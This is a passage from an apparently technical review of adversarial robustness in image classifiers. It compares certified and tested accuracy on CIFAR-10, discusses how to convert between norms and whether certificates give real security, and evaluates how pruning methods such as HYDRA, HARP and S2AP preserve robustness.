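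The two scores of 0.0% mean different things. PGD fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image, so there was almost nothing to prove. It failed to fool the adversarially trained network on 69.3% of images, but the verifier could not prove any of them robust. A proof fails when the computed lower bound on the margin is below zero, which can happen even if the network is robust on that image, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 0% to 69.3%.

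Adversarial training does nothing to keep that limit tight. It typically leaves many neurons that a verifier cannot prove stable, and each can add slack. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 3 everywhere within the budget, and 1,000 unstable neurons each add 0.01 of slack to the final bound. The verifier can then prove only that the lead is at least −7. With this much slack, the proof would fail for nearly every image, however robust the network was.

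MixTrain's certified accuracy is 18.3 points below the adversarially trained network's tested accuracy. Of that gap, 7.3 points are the difference in tested accuracy between the two networks, and 11.0 points are the difference between MixTrain's tested and certified accuracy. If PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples, the first part is roughly the robust accuracy lost by using MixTrain, and the second is roughly the robust accuracy that the bounds were too loose to prove. MixTrain also lowered clean accuracy by 8 points compared with ordinary training, whereas adversarial training did not lower it.

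### How the parts change with the budget

Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks using published settings, then attacked them and ran a fast, incomplete verifier:

| Budget | Training | Clean | Tested | Proved by the fast verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.4% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.7% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 68.8% | 50.1% |
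| 8/255 | IBP | 48.0% | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.8% | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 51.7% | 38.8% | 34.5% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 38.1% | 32.3% |

At 2/255, the tested robustness of networks trained with SABR and MTL-IBP is 18 to 19 percentage points higher than their proved robustness, but verification with more computation closes much of this gap. For the original MTL-IBP network, a fast verifier certified 51.4% of images and a complete one certified 63.2%. The fast verifier's loose bounds therefore accounted for at least 11.8 points of that network's gap.

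At 8/255, the gap between tested and proved robustness is less than 6 points for each network. No verifier could certify more than 38.8% of images for any of these networks, because the attack already makes them misclassify the rest. Closing most of the distance to 75% would therefore take a different way of training or a different kind of network, rather than better verification.

RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP network with 44.7% clean accuracy, 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.2% certified accuracy. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. The leading adversarially trained networks have no certificate to bound the attack's error in this way, so the evidence for their robustness comes from trying stronger attacks.

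For conventional networks, the stronger attacks on the leaderboard have lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by at most 0.13 percentage points. Defences with unusual components have lost more. MeanSparse adds an operation that makes the leading network's internal features sparser, which appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the operation lowered it to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. The robust accuracy of another defence, built around a differential equation, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when attacks computed on its base network were added. Many other entries' figures may be unchanged only because nobody has tried a better attack.

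### The best scores on CIFAR-10

In April 2026 the top network on RobustBench for 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, a very deep and wide convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) had already scored slightly higher using the TRADES loss, 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

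The best certificates at 8/255 come from networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if a change to the input can never change the output by more than $K$ times the size of that change. If $K$ bounds changes in the margin, a margin of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/K$. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid $K$, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a change give $K = 1024$, even if no change is doubled by all ten.

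The remedy is to build layers for which this product is tight. SortNet does this for l-infinity changes, and its certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 is still higher than that of ReLU networks. De Palma calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at this perturbation size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which reports the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks, also lists a higher result for SortNet than for its own method at 8/255.

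For l2 changes, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. The resulting certificates are deterministic and need no sampling.

The table gives the leading results for which clean accuracy and training data are also known. "M" stands for millions of weights.

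| Budget | Evidence | Source | Network | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | Tested | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, 302M | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| l-infinity 8/255 | Tested | RobustBench | WideResNet-94-16, over 302M | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| l-infinity 8/255 | Proved | Kaulen and colleagues | Seven-layer ReLU network | None | 51.0% | 35.4% |
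| l-infinity 2/255 | Proved | Kaulen and colleagues | Seven-layer ReLU network | None | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| l2 0.5 | Tested | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, 302M | 50 million generated | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| l2 36/255 (0.14) | Proved | Hu and colleagues | LipNeXt, 512M | Generated | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| l2 72/255 (0.28) | Proved | Hu and colleagues | LipNeXt, 512M | Generated | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| l2 108/255 (0.42) | Proved | Hu and colleagues | LipNeXt, 512M | Generated | 92.7% | 55.8% |

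At a budget of 2/255, adversarial distillation may have raised the record for ReLU networks to about 65%. Its gains over earlier ReLU results averaged 0.37 points across CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and were largest at this budget.

Two other approaches certify robustness at the radii common in smoothing work. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 75.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 69.6% at an l2 radius of 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. Systems of this kind can be large, and Sun and colleagues used one with 137 million weights. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses the way images cluster in a pretrained network's internal representation. It reports 90.1% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 84.5% at 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0.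 At a radius of 0.5, that result is only 8 percentage points from the best tested accuracy.

Part of the gap in the table comes from the training data. The best RobustBench network trained without extra or generated images has 58.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, which reduces the gap to the ReLU certificates from about 40 points to 23. Generated images can also help certified training. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. The l-infinity records for ReLU networks used no such images, so the 40-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the requirement for a proof.

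The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain away. The robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) examined at a perturbation budget of 8/255 have clean accuracies of 82% to 94%, while the ReLU networks with the best certificates at that budget correctly classify just over half of the unmodified images.

### Converting between norms

Comparing smoothing with l-infinity methods requires a conversion. If an attacker can change each of $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$, the l2 length of the change is greatest when every value moves by the full amount:

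$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{d\,\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change within an l-infinity budget of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most $2/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 110.85/255$, or about 0.435. The cube of allowed l-infinity changes fits inside an l2 ball of that radius, with its corners touching the surface, so a certificate that covers the ball also covers the cube.

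The share of images certified at an l2 radius of 110/255 is a lower bound on robustness at l-infinity 2/255, although Sehwag and colleagues, who used this radius in *HYDRA*, called it an upper bound. Every image certified throughout the l2 ball is also robust throughout the l-infinity cube, but an image can be robust in the cube and fail elsewhere in the ball. For example, the ball contains a change of 110 steps to a single colour value, which an attacker limited to 2 steps per value could never make. They may have called it an upper bound because the l2 radius is very nearly an upper bound on the length of the attacker's change.

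It is only "very nearly" because 110 is slightly less than 110.85. The smaller radius covers every l-infinity change up to 1.985/255. At 2/255, it misses only changes close to the corners of the cube. An attacker who moves $n$ values by at most 2 steps each makes a change with a length of at most $2\sqrt{n}$ steps, so reaching a length of 110 requires moving at least 3,025 of the 3,072 values. With $\sigma = 0.25$, increasing the radius to 110.85 steps would raise the required agreement among noisy copies from 95.8% to 95.9%. Few images are likely to fall between those thresholds, so *HYDRA*'s smoothing results are, to a good approximation, lower bounds at 2/255, apart from the small chance of sampling error.

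The table has no tested result at l-infinity 2/255, but this conversion gives an estimate. The l2 network of Wu and colleagues kept 86.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5. The l2 ball of that radius contains the whole l-infinity 2/255 cube, so the network should keep at least about 86% accuracy against l-infinity attacks of that size, unless AutoAttack missed adversarial examples inside the cube. Certificates at l2 radius 0.5 carry over without that qualification, so the denoised smoothing result becomes 62.8% at l-infinity 2/255, close to the 64.5% from ReLU networks trained for that budget, and the Gaussian-mixture result becomes 78.2%.

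An l2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover l-infinity changes of 8/255. The Gaussian-mixture method already drops to 40.5% at a radius of 1.0, and denoised smoothing to 46.6%, so l2 certificates are much less attractive for this budget. Larger images need an even larger l2 radius for the same l-infinity budget. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity changes of only about 0.66/255.

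Converting in the other direction loses much more. An l-infinity certificate at 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255 to a single value, which has an l2 length of only 3/255. The certificate therefore covers l2 changes only up to 2/255, about 1/55 of the l2 radius needed to imply the same l-infinity certificate.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certified answer may be wrong and a deployed system has no label to check it against. The image may already have been attacked, and an adversarial example far enough inside the wrong class also gets a certificate. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a deployed system gets.

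They also point out that a certificate can help an attacker by marking a region that contains no successful attack, so the attacker can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotations or other changes outside its budget.

Their broader worry is "security theater", where people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. A radius of 2, for example, means little to a user who doesn't know whether other clean images lie within that distance. Researchers also rarely compare the time and memory that different kinds of certificate need, and code written for research may not be secure enough to deploy.

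Defenders of certification can answer the central objection by assuming a limit on the attacker. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified l2 radius of 0.5, and no attacker can change an image by more than 0.3. The original image is then within 0.3 of the received one, so both get the same predicted class. Any error would also have occurred without the attack. A certificate can't reveal whether someone changed the image, but it can show that any change did not affect the prediction. Certified accuracy similarly bounds the damage from any attacker within that limit, even one the system never detects.

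Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified budget, but they question whether anyone deploying a system can know that. If a camera faces the street, almost nothing an attacker would naturally do keeps the change to each colour value within a limit of 2/255. The guarantee is more useful where another part of the system enforces the limit.

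The other objections apply at least as strongly to tested robustness. An AutoAttack score at 8/255 doesn't measure robustness to rotations either, and Athalye and colleagues showed that tests have often created false confidence. Attackers can use a certificate to see where not to search, but no search inside the certified region succeeds, however much they know. Keeping certificates secret may also be impractical for a compressed network on a phone, since anyone who extracts the weights can compute the certificates.

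Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement by saying that the word "guarantee" could make users complacent enough to cancel the benefit. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising. The risk of complacency is a good reason to state the norm, the budget and the clean accuracy next to every certificate, but a weaker reason not to certify.

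A stronger practical argument against certificates at 8/255 is the accuracy that must be given up to get them. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has 75.0% tested accuracy, while the best ReLU certificate covers 35.4%. For the certified network to be more robust in the worst case, more than half of the transformer's images that withstood AutoAttack would have to be breakable by some other attack. The known corrections to the tested accuracy of conventional adversarially trained networks are much smaller. The transformer is probably the better choice for someone who mainly wants correct answers under attack, unless the application requires a proof or the device can't hold 302 million weights.

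## Why does pruning damage robustness, and how do pruning methods limit the damage?

Robust classification seems to need more weights than ordinary classification, so pruning reduces accuracy more when the network also has to withstand attacks. But much of the damage is avoidable, because it often comes from fine-tuning on the wrong loss or from a poor choice of which weights to remove and how many to remove from each layer.

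### Sparse networks trained from scratch

In an appendix to *HYDRA*, Sehwag and colleagues trained sparse networks from scratch to isolate the effect of having fewer weights. They used VGG4, a small seven-layer network with 460,000 weights, and removed a fixed share of its connections before training. With 75% of the connections removed, ordinary training reached 0.92 of the dense network's clean accuracy, while adversarial training reached 0.79 of the dense network's robust accuracy at 2/255 and 0.74 at 8/255. Larger networks lost less, but they also lost a larger share of their robust accuracy than of their clean accuracy.

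These fractions come from separately trained networks, so they don't show that robust accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy within a single network. In a VGG-16 trained adversarially from scratch, the two fall at similar rates. The network keeps 0.86 of its clean accuracy and 0.82 of its robust accuracy with 95% of its connections missing, and 0.42 and 0.47 with 99% missing. Adversarial training also seems to make clean accuracy harder to preserve. When magnitude pruning removes 99% of a VGG-16's weights, clean accuracy drops by 9 percentage points after ordinary training and by 19.5 after adversarial training.

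### Fine-tuning on the wrong loss

Fine-tuning a pruned network on the ordinary loss takes less computation than fine-tuning on a robust loss, which requires attacking or bounding every image. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues pruned four CIFAR-10 networks by magnitude and compared fine-tuning on the ordinary loss with fine-tuning on the robust loss used in pre-training. The table shows two of these networks, a VGG-16 trained adversarially at 8/255 and a smaller convolutional network trained with MixTrain at 2/255.

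| Network and measure | Weights removed | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Robust fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, tested (43.3% unpruned) | 50% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 41.4% |
| | 75% | 28.4% | 32.9% | 40.8% |
| | 90% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 39.8% |
| MixTrain network, certified (51.0% unpruned) | 50% | 49.5% | 6.5% | 51.0% |
| | 75% | 34.2% | 2.1% | 48.6% |
| | 90% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 45.5% |

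Deleting half of the weights lowered the MixTrain network's certified accuracy by only 1.5 points, but deleting them and then applying ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 44.5 points. Sehwag and colleagues also fine-tuned the unpruned network on the ordinary loss, and its certified accuracy fell from 51% to 6.5% in five epochs. Fine-tuning therefore caused nearly all of the damage at this pruning ratio. The half-pruned network's clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.3%, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

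Adversarial fine-tuning preserved the MixTrain network's tested robustness up to high pruning ratios, but removing only a few weights still sharply reduced its certified accuracy.

Certificates are lost first because neither ordinary nor adversarial fine-tuning keeps the verifier's bounds tight, and slack in the bounds compounds from layer to layer. Suppose the true lowest margin for an image is 2.0 but the verifier can prove only 0.5, a slack of 1.5. If fine-tuning makes each of seven layers widen the bounds by an extra 10%, the slack grows by a factor of $1.1^7 \approx 1.95$, to about 2.9. The verifier can then prove only that the margin is above −0.9, so the certificate is lost even though the network is as robust as before.

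Sehwag and colleagues also found that the gradients of the ordinary and verifiable losses had opposite signs for 52% of the weights. They describe this as a conflict, but unrelated gradients would disagree in sign about 50% of the time. The ordinary loss may instead be nearly unrelated to how tight the bounds are. That is enough to explain the collapse if tight bounds are rare among networks that classify equally well, because most changes to the weights would then loosen the bounds.

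The strength of the robust loss during fine-tuning also matters. MixTrain computes bounds for only a sample of each batch, and this network was pre-trained with a sample of ten images. Fine-tuning with one image per batch made little difference after half the weights were removed (50.5% certified accuracy, against 51.0% with ten images). With 98% removed, certified accuracy fell from 28.5% to 19.0%.

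### Magnitude pruning and ADMM

Matching the losses protects robustness during fine-tuning, but it doesn't help decide which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights after any kind of training, without measuring how much the loss on attacked images depends on each weight.

Ye and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both improved on this in 2019 with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for optimisation under constraints. It maintains the dense weights $\theta$ alongside a sparse copy $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, and repeats three steps:

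1. Train $\theta$ to reduce $L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2$, where the second term pulls the weights towards the sparse copy.
2. Set $z$ to the $k$ largest entries of $\theta + u$, with zeros elsewhere.
3. Add the remaining difference $\theta - z$ to $u$, which strengthens the pull wherever the two still disagree.

Suppose pruning can keep only one of two weights, 0.30 and 0.28. The sparse copy starts as (0.30, 0), so the penalty pulls the second weight towards zero. If the second weight matters more for resisting attacks, training can raise it above the first, and the next sparse copy will keep it instead. ADMM still selects weights by magnitude, but they can adjust before the final cut.

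### HYDRA's learned importance scores

HYDRA leaves the pre-trained weights alone and searches directly for the mask that gives the lowest robust loss:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{\text{pre}} \odot m,\, x,\, y)\big] \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. $L$ can be the attack loss, a bound loss or the loss used for smoothing, so the same procedure works with all four training methods. Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so HYDRA gives every weight an adjustable importance score:

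1. Pre-train the full network on the robust loss.
2. Give each weight $\theta_i$ the starting score
$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}} \times \frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta|}$$
where the maximum is over the weights in its layer, and the fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron or filter in that layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores, usually for 20 epochs. Each forward pass uses only the weights with the largest absolute scores, and takes the same share from every layer. Each backward pass updates all the scores, including those of the weights left out.
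4. Fix the mask and fine-tune the surviving weights on the robust loss, starting from their pre-trained values.

The third step needs a workaround, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged and the true gradient is therefore zero. HYDRA uses a "straight-through" estimate, which treats the mask entry as if it rose and fell with the size of the score. If $w_i = \theta_i m_i$ is the weight after masking, this gives

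$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial |s_i|} \approx \theta_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

For a deleted weight, this value is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were restored. If the value is negative, restoring the weight would lower the loss, so the weight's score goes up.

Suppose two weights, 0.10 and 0.08, have scores equal to their values, and the pruning cut-off falls between them. The loss gradient is 0.2 with respect to the first weight and −0.5 with respect to the second. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers the first score by $0.1 \times 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ and raises the second by $0.1 \times 0.08 \times 0.5 = 0.004$. If the gradients stay the same, the scores after four steps are 0.092 and 0.096, so the method keeps the smaller weight and prunes the larger one.

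The starting scores give exactly the same mask as magnitude pruning, because every weight in a layer gets the same positive scaling factor. The search can then improve on that mask. The factor still affects how easily the scores can move. It is about 0.47 for a first layer with 27 inputs per filter and 0.036 for a later layer with 4,608. At a pruning ratio of 99%, leaving the factor out reduced robust accuracy after the search, before fine-tuning, from 35.8% to 31.6%. The exact constant in the factor seems less important, since replacing the 6 with values from 2 to 14 gave robust accuracies between 33.2% and 35.7%, with no clear trend.

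### What made HYDRA work

The main ablation compares four ways to get a sparse VGG-16 with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The unpruned network has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, scaled start (HYDRA) | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
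| Learned scores, random start | 75.3% / 44.9% | 72.4% / 42.1% | 66.3% / 36.5% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Sehwag and colleagues tried four random starts, including the one shown, and all gave similar results. They call the scaled start the key driver of HYDRA's success and say that random starts do even worse than training from scratch. That is roughly true at 90% pruning, but at 99% a random start does much better than training from scratch and slightly better than magnitude pruning. So learning the scores helps at extreme pruning ratios even from a poor start, while at 90% the search needs to start from the magnitude ranking.

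With 99% of weights removed, a network pruned by HYDRA has 17 points more robust accuracy than one trained from scratch with the same number of weights. So a network with about 153,000 weights can be much more robust than training from scratch at that size makes it. This supports the idea that a network needs many of its extra weights mainly during training. Structured pruning gave a similar result in the 2019 experiments. At 90% pruning, a VGG-16 had 69.0% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, against 59.2% and 37.8% for a network of the same size trained from scratch. Under ordinary training, the pruned network's clean accuracy was only about 4 points higher than that of the network trained from scratch.

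HYDRA also did better than ADMM. Both methods started from the same pre-trained VGG-16, and HYDRA's lead in robust accuracy grew from 0.7 points with 90% of the weights removed to 3.8 points with 99% removed (37.9% against 34.1%). On MobileNet-v2, an architecture already designed to be small, removing 99% of the weights left ADMM with 10% robust accuracy and HYDRA with 26.4%.

HYDRA's finished masks fit the idea that weight magnitude is a useful but incomplete guide to pruning. HYDRA deletes the weights closest to zero, as magnitude pruning does, but it also deletes some large weights and keeps smaller ones in their place. Five epochs of search brought most of the benefit, but robust accuracy improved substantially only once the search used about 5,000 images.

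Choosing a pruning mask can act as a form of training, and can even produce robustness that the original network lacks. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images, with 0% robust accuracy, and searched for the half of its weights that gave the lowest loss under attack. The resulting network had 43.5% robust accuracy without fine-tuning.

### How many weights each layer should keep

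HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. The layers of a VGG-16 vary widely in size, so this can leave the smallest with almost none. The network's first layer has 64 filters and 1,728 weights. Removing 99% of those weights leaves 17, so at least 47 filters lose all connection to the image. Removing 99.9% leaves one or two.

HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2023) introduced in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, learns how many weights each layer keeps along with which ones. Each layer has an adjustable rate, and an extra term in the loss penalises the network for exceeding its overall allowance:

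$$L_{\text{attack}} + \gamma \max\!\left(\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

If the allowance is 150,000 weights and the network currently keeps 300,000, the penalty is $\gamma$. It falls to zero when the network keeps 150,000. For a pruning target of 99%, HARP starts with 10% of the weights in every layer and a small $\gamma$. It then increases $\gamma$ in steps, so that the search can find robust masks before it has to meet the size limit. HARP also keeps a minimum share of the weights in each layer so that no layer disappears.

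Zhao and Wressnegger compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Without pruning, VGG-16 has 79.7% clean accuracy and 42.1% under attack, and ResNet-18 has 82.9% and 45.3%.

| Method | VGG-16, 99% removed | VGG-16, 99.9% removed | ResNet-18, 99% removed | ResNet-18, 99.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 62.3% / 32.2% | 21.3% / 16.3% | 71.4% / 37.6% | 26.4% / 18.8% |
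| HYDRA | 67.3% / 36.2% | 23.4% / 19.7% | 75.5% / 40.9% | 34.6% / 24.0% |
| HARP | 78.2% / 42.5% | 59.4% / 32.2% | 80.1% / 45.6% | 63.8% / 34.3% |

HYDRA's networks remained more robust than ADMM's under AutoAttack, but HARP later outperformed both methods. With 99% of the weights removed, HARP's networks are as robust as the unpruned ones and lose less than 3 percentage points of clean accuracy.

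The layer rates account for most of this improvement. When Zhao and Wressnegger learned only the rates and ranked the weights within each layer by magnitude, the VGG-16 kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD with 99% of its weights removed. Learning only the scores, with equal rates, gave 39.8%, and learning both gave 48.7%. With 99.9% removed, learning only the scores did better, giving 34.0% against 28.0% for learning only the rates.

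HYDRA did better with unequal layer rates from LAMP, an existing rule that ranks weights across all the layers by a rescaled magnitude. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 41.5% to 48.0% with 99% of weights removed, and from 20.6% to 36.0% with 99.9% removed. Even ADMM reached 46.4% with LAMP's rates at 99%, well above the original HYDRA. HYDRA's original results therefore understated the quality of its scores, because it pruned every layer at the same rate.

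On ImageNet, however, LAMP's rates made HYDRA worse, and HARP's advantage was much smaller. None of these methods came close to preserving ImageNet robustness with 99% of the weights removed. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ResNet-50 pruned with HARP kept 11.2% accuracy and one pruned with HYDRA kept 10.1%, compared with 28.8% for the unpruned network.

Results on SVHN also depend on the attack. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and pruned to 99% sparsity, HARP is more accurate than HYDRA under PGD (57.8% against 49.1%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (36.4% against 40.7%). HARP's 21-point drop between the two attacks suggests gradient masking, which TRADES can produce by accident. The unpruned network already drops by 15 points, so pruning with HARP may have made existing masking worse.

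### Do these rankings hold up in a common test?

Separate papers rarely use the same pre-trained networks, training losses or attacks, so their pruning results are hard to combine. Piras and colleagues proposed a common benchmark in their 2024 survey. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who include HARP's inventors, retested HYDRA and HARP using the same TRADES training and AutoAttack for both. They also introduced an addition that works with either method.

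S2AP addresses an instability in the search. Many weights have scores close to the cut-off, so a small change in the scores can swap a large number of them in or out of the mask. Before each update, S2AP shifts the scores a short distance in the direction that most increases the robust loss. It computes the update at the shifted scores, applies it, then removes the shift. This favours masks whose loss stays low when the scores move slightly. Fine-tuning applies the same idea to the surviving weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which has 45.1% before pruning:

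| Weights removed | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 45.9% |
| 90% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 41.5% | 44.7% | 45.7% |
| 99% | 33.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

HARP's advantage over HYDRA is negligible at 80% pruning and reaches 8 points at 99%. The advantage is smaller on WideResNet-28-4, where HYDRA loses nothing at 90% and trails by 2.4 points at 99%. On SVHN with a ResNet-18, HYDRA beats HARP by 1.7 to 5.6 points at all four pruning ratios. HARP is therefore the better default for heavy pruning on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't carry over reliably to other datasets.

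S2AP improved 23 of the 24 CIFAR-10 results, by at most 1.3 points. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Piras and colleagues also chose the size of the shift by its effect on robust accuracy, which may slightly inflate the gains. Still, the gains are consistent across networks, which suggests that the effect is real.

S2AP's benefit can be much smaller after fine-tuning than before it. On a VGG-16 pruned by 99% with HARP, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 36.4% before fine-tuning, but only from 41.4% to 42.0% afterwards. Fine-tuning can evidently repair much of the harm from a bad mask, so accuracy straight after pruning is a poor guide to the finished network's accuracy.

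The same tests included structured pruning, which is easier to turn into a faster network. Removing half the filters in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights, because each layer loses inputs as well as outputs. In *HYDRA*, this reduced the VGG-16's robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, whereas unstructured pruning kept 49.5% with a tenth of the weights. Unequal layer sizes also help structured pruning. When Piras and colleagues cut a ResNet-18's arithmetic operations by a factor of 15, HYDRA kept 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and HARP kept 48.3%, close to the unpruned network's 49.4%.

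There is much less evidence for transformers, even though the most robust CIFAR-10 network is a vision transformer. Piras and colleagues describe their transformer experiment as the first in adversarial pruning. They chose HYDRA to prune a small model because HARP's method for learning layer rates does not transfer directly. With a fifth of its weights removed, the model had 63.9% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, far below their convolutional networks, and both figures fell slightly with more pruning. The experiment doesn't show whether the largest robust transformers could lose 90% or 99% of their weights.

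### Combining several pruned networks

Different pruning rules keep different weights, so the resulting networks may fail on different images. In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) used four rules and three subsets of the training data to make 12 heavily pruned versions of one network. They selected a small group whose members tended to fail on different images, trained the group jointly and averaged its predictions. They pruned about 95% of each member to reach an overall pruning ratio of 80%.

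On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 ensemble had 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 48.0% for the unpruned network, 45.4% for HARP and 43.7% for HYDRA. The VGG-16 ensemble had 47.5%, compared with 44.0% for HARP and 44.9% for HYDRA. At 95% sparsity, the ResNet-18 ensemble lost its lead, probably because its members had become too small or too similar.

These results need more testing because standard attacks can overestimate the robustness of ensembles. This ensemble also runs its members one at a time and stops when the prediction looks reliable, so the function under attack can change abruptly from one image to the next. Early stopping is meant to save computation, but at an overall pruning ratio of 50% it also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.8% to 52.4%. At 80%, it hardly changed the result. An attack designed for the stopping rule would show whether the gain at 50%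 is real.

The gain depends on training the networks jointly, not just on averaging them. When the joint training left out a term that penalises confident mistakes, the ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.1% to 36.4%, below all but one of the single-network methods compared.

### Can sparsity itself help?

In some experiments, sparse networks are more robust than dense ones. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) trains networks to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches instead of photographs. Its networks with 80% of the weights removed did better than an ordinary dense baseline under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength. But the baseline had no adversarial training, so this doesn't show that pruning would improve a network that is already robust. The comparison also lacks AutoAttack, which could reveal whether the sparse networks only seem more robust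 because their gradients are less useful to an attacker.

Small amounts of pruning can be harmless when the task is easy. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST and removed up to 80% of its weights by magnitude. After retraining, accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%, compared with 91.2% without pruning.

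They mainly studied what happens when hardware faults then permanently set some of the remaining weights to zero. Such faults resemble pruning, except that they occur at random and no fine-tuning follows. With 80% of the weights faulty, clean accuracy dropped to about 12%, whereas deliberate pruning at the same ratio left it at 98.3%. Adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap became clear at fault rates above 20%.

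Earlier pruning did not make the faults consistently more harmful. With 40% of the remaining weights faulty, clean accuracy averaged 70.4% for the unpruned network, 93.6% for the network pruned to 40% and 72.4% for the one pruned to 80%. The unpruned result had a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs, so these averages can't establish that moderate pruning protects against faults. They do suggest that training a network to be robust to changed images does not protect it from faults in its weights.

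## Which of the four methods loses least when its networks are pruned?

In *HYDRA*, randomised smoothing lost the least robust accuracy, proportionally, when its networks were pruned. They kept 88–98% of it with 99% of their weights removed, while MixTrain's networks kept the least. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because Sehwag and colleagues measured robustness differently for each method and trained CROWN-IBP and MixTrain on much smaller networks.

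### The four-way experiment

They tested each method on two networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For adversarial training and randomised smoothing, they used VGG-16 (15.3 million weights) and WideResNet-28-4 (6.1 million). CROWN-IBP and MixTrain worked only on small networks without batch normalisation, so they tested these on CNN-large (2.46 million weights in four convolutional and three fully connected layers) and CNN-small (210,000 weights in two layers of each kind).

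| Training | Budget | How they measured robust accuracy | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | l-infinity 8/255 | PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts | Upper limit |
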